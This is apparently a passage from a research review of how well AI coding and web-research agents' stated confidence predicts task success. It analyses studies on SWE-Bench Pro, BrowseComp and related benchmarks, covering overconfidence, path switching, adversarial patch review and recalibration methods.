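Kaddour and colleagues gave a second instance of the same model the agent's trajectory up to 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps, counting both tool calls and reasoning turns. They prompted this forecaster to consider whether the approach was sound, whether the agent had found the root cause, and whether there were signs of confusion. The table gives the results on the 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

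| Model (base rate) | Checkpoint | Mean forecast | Gap (points) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 25% | 67% | +32 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| | 50% | 63% | +28 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| | 75% | 47% | +12 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 25% | 87% | +65 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| | 50% | 80% | +58 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| | 75% | 67% | +45 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 25% | 58% | +31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
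| | 50% | 37% | +10 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| | 75% | 17% | −10 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

All three models started out far too confident and lowered their forecasts as they worked, which narrowed the gap between forecast and actual success. But confidence fell about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed, and at every checkpoint the mean forecasts for the two groups were within 5 points of each other. It fell on 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's tasks and 97% of Claude's. Kaddour and colleagues call this pattern "cold feet" and describe the doubt as uninformative.

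A calibrated forecaster could not lose confidence in this way, because its rises and falls should cancel out across tasks. If forecasts fall on 97% of tasks, rises on the other 3% can add at most 3 points to the mean, so the average fall can be only slightly more than 3 points. Claude's mean forecast fell by 41 points between the first and last checkpoints. It had started 31 points too high, which would justify a fall of about that size, but the forecasts should then have fallen much further on runs heading for failure than on the others.

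Claude's forecasts fell by an average of 46 points on tasks it completed successfully and 38 points on tasks it failed. The correlation between the change in confidence and success was weak (−0.20, p = 0.04) and could be due to chance, since it was one of three such tests. GPT-5.2-Codex's correlation was practically zero. Gemini's was 0.15, meaning its confidence fell slightly less on successes, but this was not statistically significant.

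Claude's errors changed direction during the run. At 75% of the steps, its mean forecast was 10 points below its success rate. Kaddour and colleagues write in their abstract that all results exhibit overconfidence, and they repeat the claim in the version they presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but their own figure for Claude contradicts it. The shortfall is about two standard errors, so its exact size is uncertain, but Claude was clearly not overconfident on average at that point.

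Claude's ECE at that checkpoint is 0.21, about twice the gap, so its forecasts must still have been too high in some ranges, even though they were too low on average. Forecasts that were too low account for about 0.155 of the error and forecasts that were too high for about 0.055, though with 100 tasks some of both is noise.

A study's conclusion about Claude therefore depends on when the experimenter asks for the forecast. Claude's mean forecast crossed the base rate between the last two checkpoints. An experimenter who asked only at that moment would have found no gap between the two, even though the AUROC was 0.52, barely above chance, at both checkpoints. Any forecast that starts too high and declines steadily will eventually match the base rate, regardless of what the forecaster has learned.

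Only Gemini 3 Pro's discrimination improved, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64. It completed just 22 tasks, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.07, and the result is at most weak evidence of improvement.

The task with the clearly written issue does not follow the average trend. The in-advance forecaster had given it a 72% chance of success, and the mid-task forecast rose to 78% because the agent had diagnosed the problem correctly and knew what code to add, yet the patch failed. A correct diagnosis is evidence of progress, but many failing runs presumably reach one too, so by Bayes' rule it should raise the forecast only a little.

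Kaddour and colleagues wanted to know whether an operator could use such forecasts to stop failing runs early or pass them to a person. The most favourable case in the table is Claude at the first checkpoint, with an AUROC of 0.62. If the operator stops the half of the runs with the lower forecasts at that point, this saves 37.5% of the steps and loses about 38% of the successes, so each success takes about as many steps as before. These estimates assume that all runs are equally long and that the forecasts for successes and for failures follow bell curves of equal width. Waiting until halfway saves only a quarter of the steps. With Gemini's AUROC of 0.64 at that point, the operator would lose about 35% of the successes, and each remaining one would take about 15% more steps than before. With Claude's 0.52, the loss would be 48%. Gemini would need an AUROC of about 0.73 at halfway to break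 even. Early stopping could still be worthwhile if it also saved something else, such as the time a person spends reviewing bad patches.

### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

The two studies' results differ most for Claude. Every Sonnet model that Barkan and colleagues tested became more confident during its runs, while Opus 4.5 lost most of its confidence in Kaddour and colleagues' study. The studies differ in who made the forecast, how often, the wording, the tasks and the models. Neither study varied these one at a time, so the explanations below are conjectures, though some fit the evidence better than others.

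Forecasting its own run does not always make an agent more confident. GPT-4o lost confidence while forecasting its own runs, and so did the web-research agents in *Last Step Matters*, which stated their confidence with each tool call and fell from a mean of 77% halfway through to 65% at the end. An agent may still be slow to doubt an approach it chose, a bias that a second instance would not share. *Last Step Matters* also collected confidence through a separate model call after each step, and the ability of those forecasts to predict failure developed in the same way as that of the forecasts stated with tool calls. This result concerns how well the forecasts separate failures from successes, and it leaves open whether a separate reviewer with its own instructions would have a different mean confidence.

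The number of forecasts may also matter. An agent that states a probability after every call has all its earlier forecasts in the conversation, and the easiest next answer is one close to the last. This could make its forecasts drift smoothly and respond too little to bad news, but it would not explain why they drift upwards.

The two studies also take their last forecasts at different points. Barkan and colleagues' late values include the forecast each agent made as it submitted its edits, and an agent usually submits when it believes it has finished. Kaddour and colleagues' last checkpoint comes with a quarter of the steps left, when the agent may not have a complete patch. Reviewers built on Claude gave the finished patches a mean 61% chance of success, up from 17% at the last checkpoint, although they judged the patches without seeing the trajectories. Confidence might fall while an agent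 searches for a fix and recover once it has one. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Sonnet models gained confidence quickly early in the runs that went on to succeed.

The wording of the question is a more promising explanation. Barkan and colleagues told their agents they had more calls than they needed and asked about their chances of success with the calls remaining. Kaddour and colleagues told their forecaster to look for signs of confusion. Almost any record of debugging contains failed commands, wrong guesses and tests that fail on purpose, so a forecaster looking for confusion will find some in successful and failed runs alike. Its confidence would then fall on both, as it did in the experiment. Wording also affected estimates for finished patches, which were lower when reviewers were told to look for bugs. But neither team asked a model both questions about the same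 run.

Differences between the benchmarks could have contributed. SWE-bench Verified's problems are all in Python, and according to Epoch AI most would take a human engineer less than an hour. SWE-Bench Pro requires larger changes across several files, which give an agent more chances to run into visible trouble. Epoch AI also rates the risk of contamination in SWE-bench Verified as high, so models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training. A model that has memorized part of a fix might grow confident quickly. Easier tasks still would not justify the Sonnet models' rising forecasts, which were already too high at the start.

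The studies have no model in common, and the models Kaddour and colleagues tested are generally newer. This age difference does little to explain the contrast within the Claude family, since Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 have the same version number but their forecasts moved in opposite directions. Among OpenAI's models, the oldest, GPT-4o, and the newest, GPT-5.2-Codex, lost confidence as they worked, while none of the models released between them became substantially less overconfident.

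## When a web-research agent's confidence begins to predict failure

A web-research agent answers a question by searching and opening pages, often for dozens of steps. Unlike a coding agent, it has no tests to run along the way. For most of a run, its stated confidence is a poor predictor of whether its answer will be right, but it becomes a good predictor at the last step. *Last Step Matters* provides the most detailed evidence for this pattern and proposes an explanation.

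### What the agents had to be confident about

The researchers tested five open-weight models, ranging in size from Qwen3.5-27B (27 billion parameters) to Kimi K2.6 (a trillion), on questions from three benchmarks. They sampled 200 of the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025 whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. They also used all 289 questions from its Chinese-language counterpart, which Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) introduced in *BrowseComp-ZH*, and 157 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities.

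Each agent could search Google and read web pages, with a limit of 80 tool calls. The average run took 32 steps on BrowseComp, 21 on BrowseComp-ZH and 14 on Humanity's Last Exam. Every model attempted every question eight times, for a total of 25,840 runs.

With each tool call, the agent gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. In the main runs, this score was meant to reflect how likely the step was to retrieve relevant information, not how likely the agent was to answer the question correctly. The prompt also included instructions to give a low score if, for example, a search was vague or similar searches had already failed. These scores are not mid-task forecasts in the usual sense, because an agent could reasonably be 90% sure that a page will be useful and 20% sure that it will ever find the answer.

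At the last step, the agent is probably asked a different question than at earlier steps. Its set-up follows *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose prompt asks how sure the agent is that its final answer is correct. If so, some of the improvement at the last step comes from asking about the outcome, which the earlier prompts did not do.

The researchers partly checked for this by trying two other prompts with one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on the two BrowseComp benchmarks. Both prompts asked for the probability that continuing on the current path would lead to the correct answer. Scores were again weak early on and improved sharply at the end, so the wording of the main prompt cannot be the whole explanation. These prompts still leave out the chance that the agent will drop its current path and succeed on another.

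### The time course

To compare runs of different lengths, the researchers used only those with at least 11 steps and marked 11 evenly spaced points in each, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point, they calculated the AUROC for each of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The table gives each model's average over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Parameters | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | Last step |
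|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7 | 355 billion | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Mean | | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

The mean hardly changes between 20% and 70% of the run, although the agent reads many more pages in that time. It is still below 0.70 at 90%. GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp has one of the steepest rises, from 0.70 at 90% of the run to 0.93 at the last step. In a run of average length, those two points are about three steps apart.

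Kimi K2.6, the largest model, solved the most tasks and had the best scores midway, but it had the lowest AUROC at the end. The midway scores of the other four models did not follow the order of their size or success rate.

As with the checkpoints in the coding experiments, a live monitor could not locate these intermediate points. It could recognise the last step, though, because the agent gives its answer there.

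### Why more signals did not help

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and these probabilities offer another way to measure uncertainty. The researchers calculated four measures from them at each step, including perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the text it produced, and entropy, which is high when the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens.

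At the end of the run, each of the four measures had an average AUROC between 0.66 and 0.70 across the 15 combinations, using whichever way of summarising the run worked best for that measure. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.84 and beat all four in every combination. This is likely because token probabilities mostly reflect how predictable the wording is, and an agent can write a predictably worded search query about the wrong person.

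Another family of measures compares the answers from several runs at the same question, assuming that a model whose answers vary is probably wrong. With eight runs per question, these measures did better than token probabilities but mostly worse than stated confidence. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where a measure of how much the answers varied in meaning had AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.82 for the two models tested, against 0.76 and 0.74 for stated confidence. These measures take eight times as much compute and need finished answers, so they cannot be used to detect failure partway through a run.

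The researchers also trained classifiers on stated confidence and the four token measures together, using two forms of logistic regression and a method based on decision trees. None predicted failure better than stated confidence alone at any point in the run. Using the lowest confidence score so far instead of the latest raised the halfway AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62. Combining signals helps when each adds information about the outcome that the others lack. Here all five came from the same model working on the same line of search, and if the model was about to drop that line, none of them had much to do with the final answer.

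The agents' behaviour was a better early warning of failure than their confidence. A second model, GLM-5.1, read the first part of GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs and looked for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. It stayed ahead until the last step, when confidence scored 0.93 and the monitor 0.81. Some of the early lead may come from setting checkpoints as fractions of a run's total length. Half of a long run contains more failed searches than half of a short one, and long runs fail more often, so the monitor could be detecting total length, which a live monitor would not know.

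In *K-BrowseComp*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found a similar link between effort and failure on 300 web-research questions about Korea, with a limit of ten searches per question. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 7.1 searches when it was right and 9.2 when it was wrong. Seven of the nine other models also averaged at least one more search on wrong answers than on right ones.

### Changing direction

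*Last Step Matters* attributes the weak early signal to path switching, where an agent abandons its current direction of search and tries another. In one example run, the agent had to find someone who was headmaster of a school from the 1940s to the 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate, and became an ambassador in the 1970s. The answer is Francis L. Bartels.

| Step | What the agent did | Confidence | New direction? |
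|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for a headmaster who became an ambassador in the 1970s | 70% | |
| 2 | Reworded the same search | 65% | |
| 3 | Searched for a headmaster whose student won a Nobel Prize | 60% | Yes |
| 4 | Searched for the laureate, school, headmaster and ambassador together | 55% | Yes |
| 5 | Opened the Wikipedia article on Bartels | 85% | |
| 6 | Searched for Nobel laureates among the former pupils of Mfantsipim School | 90% | |
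| 7 | Confirmed the answer | 95% | |

The agent gave scores of 70% and 65% to a search that used only one of the three clues, which it abandoned after two steps. It gave 55% to the search that led to Bartels. An operator who stopped any run scoring below 60% would have ended this one a step before the agent reached the right page. The drop from 70% to 55% also fits the prompt's instruction to lower the score after similar searches had failed. That instruction is sensible for rating a search, but it makes the score a misleading forecast of the outcome.

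To count switches, the researchers searched the agents' text for 24 patterns such as "let me try a different approach". On 200 runs that people had also labelled, nearly everything this method flagged was a real switch, but it missed about a quarter of them. The true numbers are therefore probably somewhat higher than these:

| Benchmark | Runs with at least one switch | Average switches per run |
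|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 86.8% | 8.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 69.7% | 4.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 36.9% | 1.3 |

The researchers then lined up the runs at their last detected switch and measured the rank correlation between confidence and correctness, which is 0 when there is no relation and 1 when the relation is perfect. In the five steps before the switch, the correlation stayed below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after the switch, it was 0.3 to 0.5.

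Confidence on correct and incorrect runs also diverged late in the run. At the last step, confidence was 15 points above its average over the first 70% of the run on correct runs and 6 points below it on incorrect ones.

A drop of only 6 points means that many agents remain fairly sure of wrong answers. Lee and colleagues describe one way this happens, called candidate capture, in which an agent settles on a plausible candidate before checking all the clues and then searches only for confirmation. In their example, an agent asked about a song from a television drama's soundtrack fixed on the wrong drama early and returned a song from that one. Switching too rarely can also make confidence misleading, because an agent that stays on a wrong path keeps finding pages that seem to support it.

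### Cause or association

Harder questions could make agents switch more and also make their early confidence less reliable, without either effect causing the other. To test this, the researchers grouped the questions in GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs by how many of the eight attempts succeeded. From just before the last switch to five steps after it, AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones, and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones, so difficulty alone does not account for the change.

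Timing is a more serious problem. Nobody can tell which switch is the last until the run is over. After the last switch, the agent has read more and is closer to an answer than before it, so its confidence might become more reliable even if switching had no effect. The study doesn't compare runs that switched with runs that did not at the same distance from the end, which a fair test would require.

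The researchers also compared web research with terminal tasks, where commands change files and so make it harder to start again in a new direction. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, three of the models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through, higher than on the research tasks and mostly higher than Kaddour and colleagues found halfway through coding runs. Agents switched direction in 50.0% of terminal runs, compared with 86.8% on BrowseComp, which fits the explanation.

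On Humanity's Last Exam, agents switched paths in only 36.9% of runs, less often than on the terminal tasks, yet their confidence was a weak predictor until near the end. The frequency of switching therefore can't be the only factor. Switching clearly makes some early scores irrelevant, as in the headmaster run, but how much of the weak signal it explains is unknown. In the main runs, a score that rated one search at a time would have been a poor forecast even for an agent that never switched paths.

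### Stepping in midway or starting again

Operators need to know when to act on low confidence. The researchers tested a simple rule that predicts failure whenever confidence is below a threshold, both halfway through runs and at the end. About 62% of runs failed. The last two columns convert the published averages into approximate counts per 100 runs.

| Rule | Flagged runs that failed | Failing runs flagged | Failures flagged (of 62) | Successes flagged (of 38) |
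|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80, halfway | 68% | 62% | 38 | 18 |
| Below 90, halfway | 64% | 96% | 60 | 33 |
| Below 80, last step | 95% | 46% | 29 | 2 |
| Below 90, last step | 88% | 76% | 47 | 6 |

Halfway through a run, the rule with a threshold of 90 flags almost every run. With a threshold of 80, it would interrupt nearly half of the runs that would have succeeded. At the last step, the stricter rule catches three-quarters of the failures and wrongly flags about one in six successful runs.

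The researchers then reproduced two existing methods that act on confidence at different times. The mid-run method, *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026), has the agent state its confidence and doubts with every action. If the confidence is below the threshold, the agent holds back the action, receives its own doubts as a prompt, and drafts several alternatives. The system then picks the alternative with the best combination of confidence and agreement.

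Zhang and colleagues had reported that the method raised success in simulated environments from 63.6% to 74.3% on household tasks and from 29.3% to 42.9% on shopping tasks. On the household tasks, it turned 14.3% of all tasks from failure to success and 3.6% from success to failure. (Their paper describes these figures as shares of the failures and of the successes, but their difference matches the 10.7-point gain only if they are shares of all tasks.) They also noticed that reflection often raised confidence more on runs that went on to fail, partly because those runs started from lower scores. In hopeless cases, reflection could make the agent more confident in a bad plan.

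The other method, from Ou and colleagues, checks confidence only after the agent finishes. If the final confidence is below the threshold, the agent starts over with only a list of its rejected answers and an instruction to find a different one. After ten attempts, it returns the answer with the highest confidence.

In the reproduction, the threshold was 80 for reflecting midway and 90 for starting again. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps with both models tested and on all three benchmarks, and accuracy kept rising with each extra attempt. *Last Step Matters* presents this comparison as a graph without listing the accuracies. The original results of Ou and colleagues on BrowseComp give an idea of what restarting can achieve:

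| Method | gpt-oss-120b: accuracy | Attempts | DeepSeek-V3.1: accuracy | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 1 | 29.5% | 1 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5% | 10 | 36.7% | 10 |
| Restart when final confidence is low | 54.5% | 3.9 | 41.8% | 5.7 |
| At least one of ten attempts correct | 70.3% | 10 | 68.6% | 10 |

In the last row, both models found the right answer at least once in ten tries on about 70% of the questions, so any method that allows more tries and chooses sensibly among them will improve accuracy. Part of the advantage of restarting over reflecting midway must therefore come from the fresh attempts, not from better-timed confidence. Confidence does help, since restarting beat a majority vote on BrowseComp with far fewer attempts. On the Chinese questions, though, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 59.9% with the majority vote and 54.3% with restarting.

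Restarting is also easy in web research because searching and reading don't change anything. An agent that has edited files or sent messages would first have to undo those actions.

### How high the scores are

A threshold of 90 works because the agent's confidence scores are too high. If they were calibrated, it would be far too strict, since it would discard answers with an 85% chance of being right. Ou and colleagues found that answers with confidence below 70% were almost never correct. Between 90% and 94%, even the better of their two models was right only 53% of the time, and accuracy was more than double the overall average only above 95%. Scores can be this overconfident and still have a good AUROC.

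In *Last Step Matters*, mean confidence at the last step was 65.0%, and the success rate in the same analysis was 30.8%. The ECE was 0.342, which equals the gap between them, so the error was again practically all overconfidence. Mean confidence was 77% halfway through, but that larger gap is harder to interpret because those scores rated individual searches.

The published averages are also not quite consistent. If 31% of runs are correct, a rise of 15 points on those runs and a fall of 6 on the rest would leave the mean almost unchanged, but the reported mean fell by 12 points between halfway and the end. The figures presumably cover different sets of runs.

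Earlier calibration results on this kind of question were worse. OpenAI asked for a confidence score with each BrowseComp answer, and Zhou and colleagues did the same in 2025 for their Chinese questions. On the Chinese questions, models without web access had calibration errors (ECE as a percentage) from 42% to 80%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that adding search makes calibration worse, and noted that OpenAI had observed the same on BrowseComp. Their main example was DeepSeek-R1, whose error rose from 59% to 65% with search.

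But its accuracy also fell, from 23.2% to 7.6%. If its confidence scores were too high throughout, its mean confidence must have dropped from about 82% to 73%. The model would then have become less confident with search, and its calibration error would have grown only because its accuracy fell by more than its confidence did. OpenAI's Deep Research, which also uses search, had both the highest accuracy (42.9%) and the lowest calibration error (9%). The grading prompt, taken from BrowseComp, also set confidence to 100% whenever an answer came without a confidence score, which would inflate the calibration error of any system that often left the score out.

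Newer models still have large calibration errors. On the Korean questions, GPT-5.5 answered 45.7% correctly with a calibration error of 32%. Three other models answered between 30.0% and 30.7% correctly, but their calibration errors were 18% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro), 27% (GLM-5.1) and 38% (GPT-5.4-mini). Since their accuracy was almost the same, these differences must come from how the models state their confidence.

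*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of more recent models on question-answering tasks for agents, found a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 and was right about 82% of the time. That 16-point gap is close to the largest possible at that success rate, since confidence cannot exceed 100. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the ordinary condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

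## Estimates made after the work is finished

Once an agent has finished, a forecaster can read the patch, trace the changed code and look for unhandled cases instead of predicting what the agent will do. Checking a solution is also often easier than finding one, as with a sudoku.

Probability theory gives another reason to expect better forecasts after the work is finished. A well-calibrated forecaster improves on the base rate's Brier score by the variance of its forecasts across tasks. More information can only increase this variance or leave it unchanged, so it never makes the expected score worse. Suppose an agent completes 30% of its tasks. Forecasting 30% for every task gives a score of 0.21. If reading the patches lets the forecaster split the tasks into two equal groups with success rates of 50% and 10%, its score improves to 0.17.

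The models that reviewed finished patches on SWE-Bench Pro gained nothing of the kind.

### Reviewing a finished patch

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the reviewers could read and search the patched repository but could not run anything, so they could not see test results. The prompt asked them to review the patch and estimate the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Base rate | Mean estimate | Gap (points) | ECE | AUROC, in advance | AUROC, finished patch |
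|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | +38 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | +55 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | +34 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models separated successes from failures slightly less well after seeing the patch than before it existed, but none of the differences is significant. The 95% interval for finished patches runs from 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. Three changes in the same direction would occur by chance one time in four. The results support only the conclusion that seeing the patch did not help, although it should have.

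The Brier scores suggest that reviewing the finished patch made the estimates somewhat worse. Subtracting each model's average overestimate from its estimates leaves an error of about 0.25 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.24 for Claude and 0.35 for Gemini. The models' in-advance forecasts had smaller errors after the same correction. Always forecasting the base rate would also have done better, because the reviewers' estimates varied from patch to patch for reasons that had little to do with the outcome.

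Gemini's ECE is 11 points larger than its gap, so some of its estimates must have been too low. Its scores are consistent with estimates near 100% for about four in five patches and near 0% for the rest, with 20% to 25% of each group passing. In that case, its estimates would amount to yes-or-no answers, and the patches it rejected would be about as likely to pass as those it accepted.

Across all models and ways of asking, 62% of the estimates for failing tasks were 70% or higher, while 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%. Kaddour and colleagues call this overconfidence "strikingly asymmetric". But any forecaster that gives high estimates to everything would show the same asymmetry, so it adds little information beyond the gap between predicted and actual success rates. The standard reviewers gave 72% of failing patches an estimate of 70% or higher, which is a more useful figure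 for a team relying on reviews.

### Anchoring on a plausible solution

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch anchors the reviewing agent, which judges whether the code looks reasonable and stops thinking about what makes the task hard.

For example, on the dark-mode task in the qutebrowser web browser, the in-advance forecaster estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent could not look up an identifier it needed. The reviewer of the finished patch estimated 82%, but the patch failed. The reviewer had listed what the patch added, including a new setting and a check for the right software version, and found that the "logic seems sound".

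The reviewer had no outside reference either, so it had no more information than the forecaster about whether the identifier was right. Its only new evidence was a coherent patch. By Bayes' rule, a rise from 45% to 82% is justified only if a patch that looks this good is about 5.6 times as common among successful attempts as among failed ones. Current coding agents write coherent patches whether or not they have solved the problem, so the true ratio is probably much smaller.

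The patch for the task with the clearly written issue also failed. The mid-task forecast had already been 78%, and the reviewer of the finished patch gave it a 92% chance of success, describing it as a small, focused change that added the missing method.

Two cases can illustrate anchoring but cannot establish it. A direct test would have some reviewers list the main risks before seeing the patch and others list them afterwards.

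### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

In an adversarial review, the reviewer looks for bugs before it states a probability. Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer that its job was to find problems such as edge cases, failure modes and gaps, and instructed it to explore the surrounding code and report any flaws. The reviewer had the same information and read-only access as in the standard review.

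For example, one patch to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, added an identifier to the list of fields that a search fetches by default. The standard reviewer saw a small change that matched how the code treated similar identifiers, and gave it an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer followed the data further and found that the function that assembles the response would still leave the field out. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

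On the task with the clearly written issue, the adversarial reviewer still gave an estimate of 85% because it judged its concerns too minor to affect the main use.

The table compares the two kinds of review on all the tasks. Its last two columns show how many points the estimate fell on average when the reviewer had to look for bugs.

| Model | Mean estimate, standard | Mean estimate, adversarial | ECE | AUROC | Fall on passing patches | Fall on failing patches |
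|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 61% | 0.42 to 0.30 | 0.58 to 0.55 | 11 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 62% | 0.66 to 0.53 | 0.51 to 0.57 | 5 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 47% | 0.37 to 0.24 | 0.55 to 0.64 | 8 | 16 |

The adversarial reviews had the lowest ECE of any method for all three models, but their estimates were still 20 to 40 points too high on average. The share of failing patches with an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%.

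They also cost more than twice as much, at $0.52 a task against $0.23, because the reviewers took 23.4 steps on average instead of 12.7. The experiment therefore changed two things at once, and some of the improvement may come from reading more code, which a standard reviewer might also do if its prompt required more steps.

### Lower numbers or better information

When most patches fail, any instruction that lowers every estimate will improve calibration, even if the reviewer finds no new evidence. Kaddour and colleagues checked for this by comparing how far the estimates fell for patches that passed and for patches that failed. A reviewer that finds real bugs should lower its estimates much more for the patches that failed.

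The bug-finding prompt led GPT-5.2-Codex to lower its estimates almost equally on successes and failures (p = 0.70), and its AUROC did not improve. Gemini lowered its estimates 13 points more on failures than on successes, and Claude 8 points more. Both models' AUROCs rose, but neither difference is significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). If the true differences are this large, an experiment would need roughly 440 tasks for Gemini and 270 for Claude to have an 80% chance of detecting them.

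If adversarial review only lowers the numbers, an operator can get the same result more cheaply by correcting them afterwards. Platt scaling is a standard way to do this. It turns each raw estimate $s$ into a new probability with an S-shaped curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha s + \beta)}}$$

The operator chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit the curve to past results as closely as possible. If the raw estimates carry no information about whether a patch is correct, the best $\alpha$ is close to zero and every patch gets roughly the base rate. If they are very informative, the curve is steep and the new probabilities spread out.

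Platt scaling reduced the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's standard reviews to 0.01, far below the 0.30 of the adversarial reviews. But the scaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.58. If the estimates for passing and failing patches follow bell curves of equal width, about two-thirds of the rescaled estimates would lie between 28% and 42%, and only one or two patches in a hundred would get more than 50%. The Brier score would be about 0.223, hardly better than the 0.228 from answering with the base rate of 35% every time.

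Kaddour and colleagues do not report testing the scaling on tasks that were not used to fit the curve. The low ECE suggests that they fitted and scored it on the same tasks. On 100 new tasks, even a forecaster that correctly gave every patch a 35% chance of success would have an average ECE of about 0.04, because the number of successes varies by chance. Fitting the curve to the tasks being scored removes most of this error, since it makes the mean estimate equal to the observed success rate. A curve fitted on SWE-Bench Pro would also give wrong estimates in a repository where the agent solves 60% of its tasks.

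*DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia and asked for its confidence after each answer. The paper then applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal scores for the possible replies by a constant so that it favours its first choice less strongly. Averaged over eight sets of questions, the ECE improved from 0.518 to 0.151, but the AUROC fell from 0.552 to 0.538. The scaling had made the confidence scores nearly constant. The Brier score ended at 0.249, almost exactly the result of always answering 50%. On seven of the eight sets, the remaining ECE was also within about 0.01 of the gap between 50% and the model's accuracy, which is the ECE of a constant 50% forecast.

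### Combining estimates

Kaddour and colleagues also combined each model's in-advance forecast with its standard review of the finished patch, in three ways.

| Estimate used | GPT-5.2-Codex: ECE | AUROC | Gemini 3 Pro: ECE | AUROC | Claude Opus 4.5: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished patch only | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Lower of the two | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
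| Average | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Higher of the two | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

Taking the lower estimate improved calibration for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude but did not change their ranking of the patches. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that when the two estimates disagree, the more cautious one is usually correct. But when 65% to 78% of the attempts fail, that is bound to happen even if the cautious estimate isn't based on any flaw found in the patch.

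Taking the higher of the estimates made before and after seeing the patch gave the worst calibration but the best ranking for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude. A patch then scores low only if the model had doubts both times, which may be a better warning of failure than doubts at one point alone. The combination did not improve the ranking for Gemini, and with 100 tasks the improvement for the other two models could easily be due to chance.

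Agreement between different models offers little more protection. The three models' in-advance forecasts mostly agreed, but only 13% of the shared predictions were right. Their adversarial reviews agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. Kaddour and colleagues see the greater disagreement as a welcome sign of real uncertainty, but an overseer who trusted unanimous reviews would still have been wrong more often than not. However, each model was judging its own patch, so a shared prediction could not be right for all three when their attempts had different outcomes.

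### Rating one's own work

A model might overrate its own patches because it recognises their style. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini each review patches from both models. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches a 74% chance of success on average and Gemini's 51%, a significant difference. Gemini rated its own patches lower than GPT-5.2-Codex's, at 72% and 91%.

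Kaddour and colleagues interpret this as self-preference in one model and the opposite in the other. A simpler reading is that both reviewers rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher, and those patches passed more often over the full 100 tasks (35% against 22%). Either way, the estimates were too high for every pairing of reviewer and patch author, so self-preference cannot be the main cause of the overconfidence.

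Where code appears in a conversation may affect a model's rating of it more than who wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write a patch for a SWE-bench issue in a single step and then rate its correctness on a ten-point scale. Ratings made in a new conversation separated passing from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model rated its patch in the same reply as the patch, and to 0.92 when it did so in its next reply, mostly because incorrect patches received higher ratings. In a related test on insecure patches, telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

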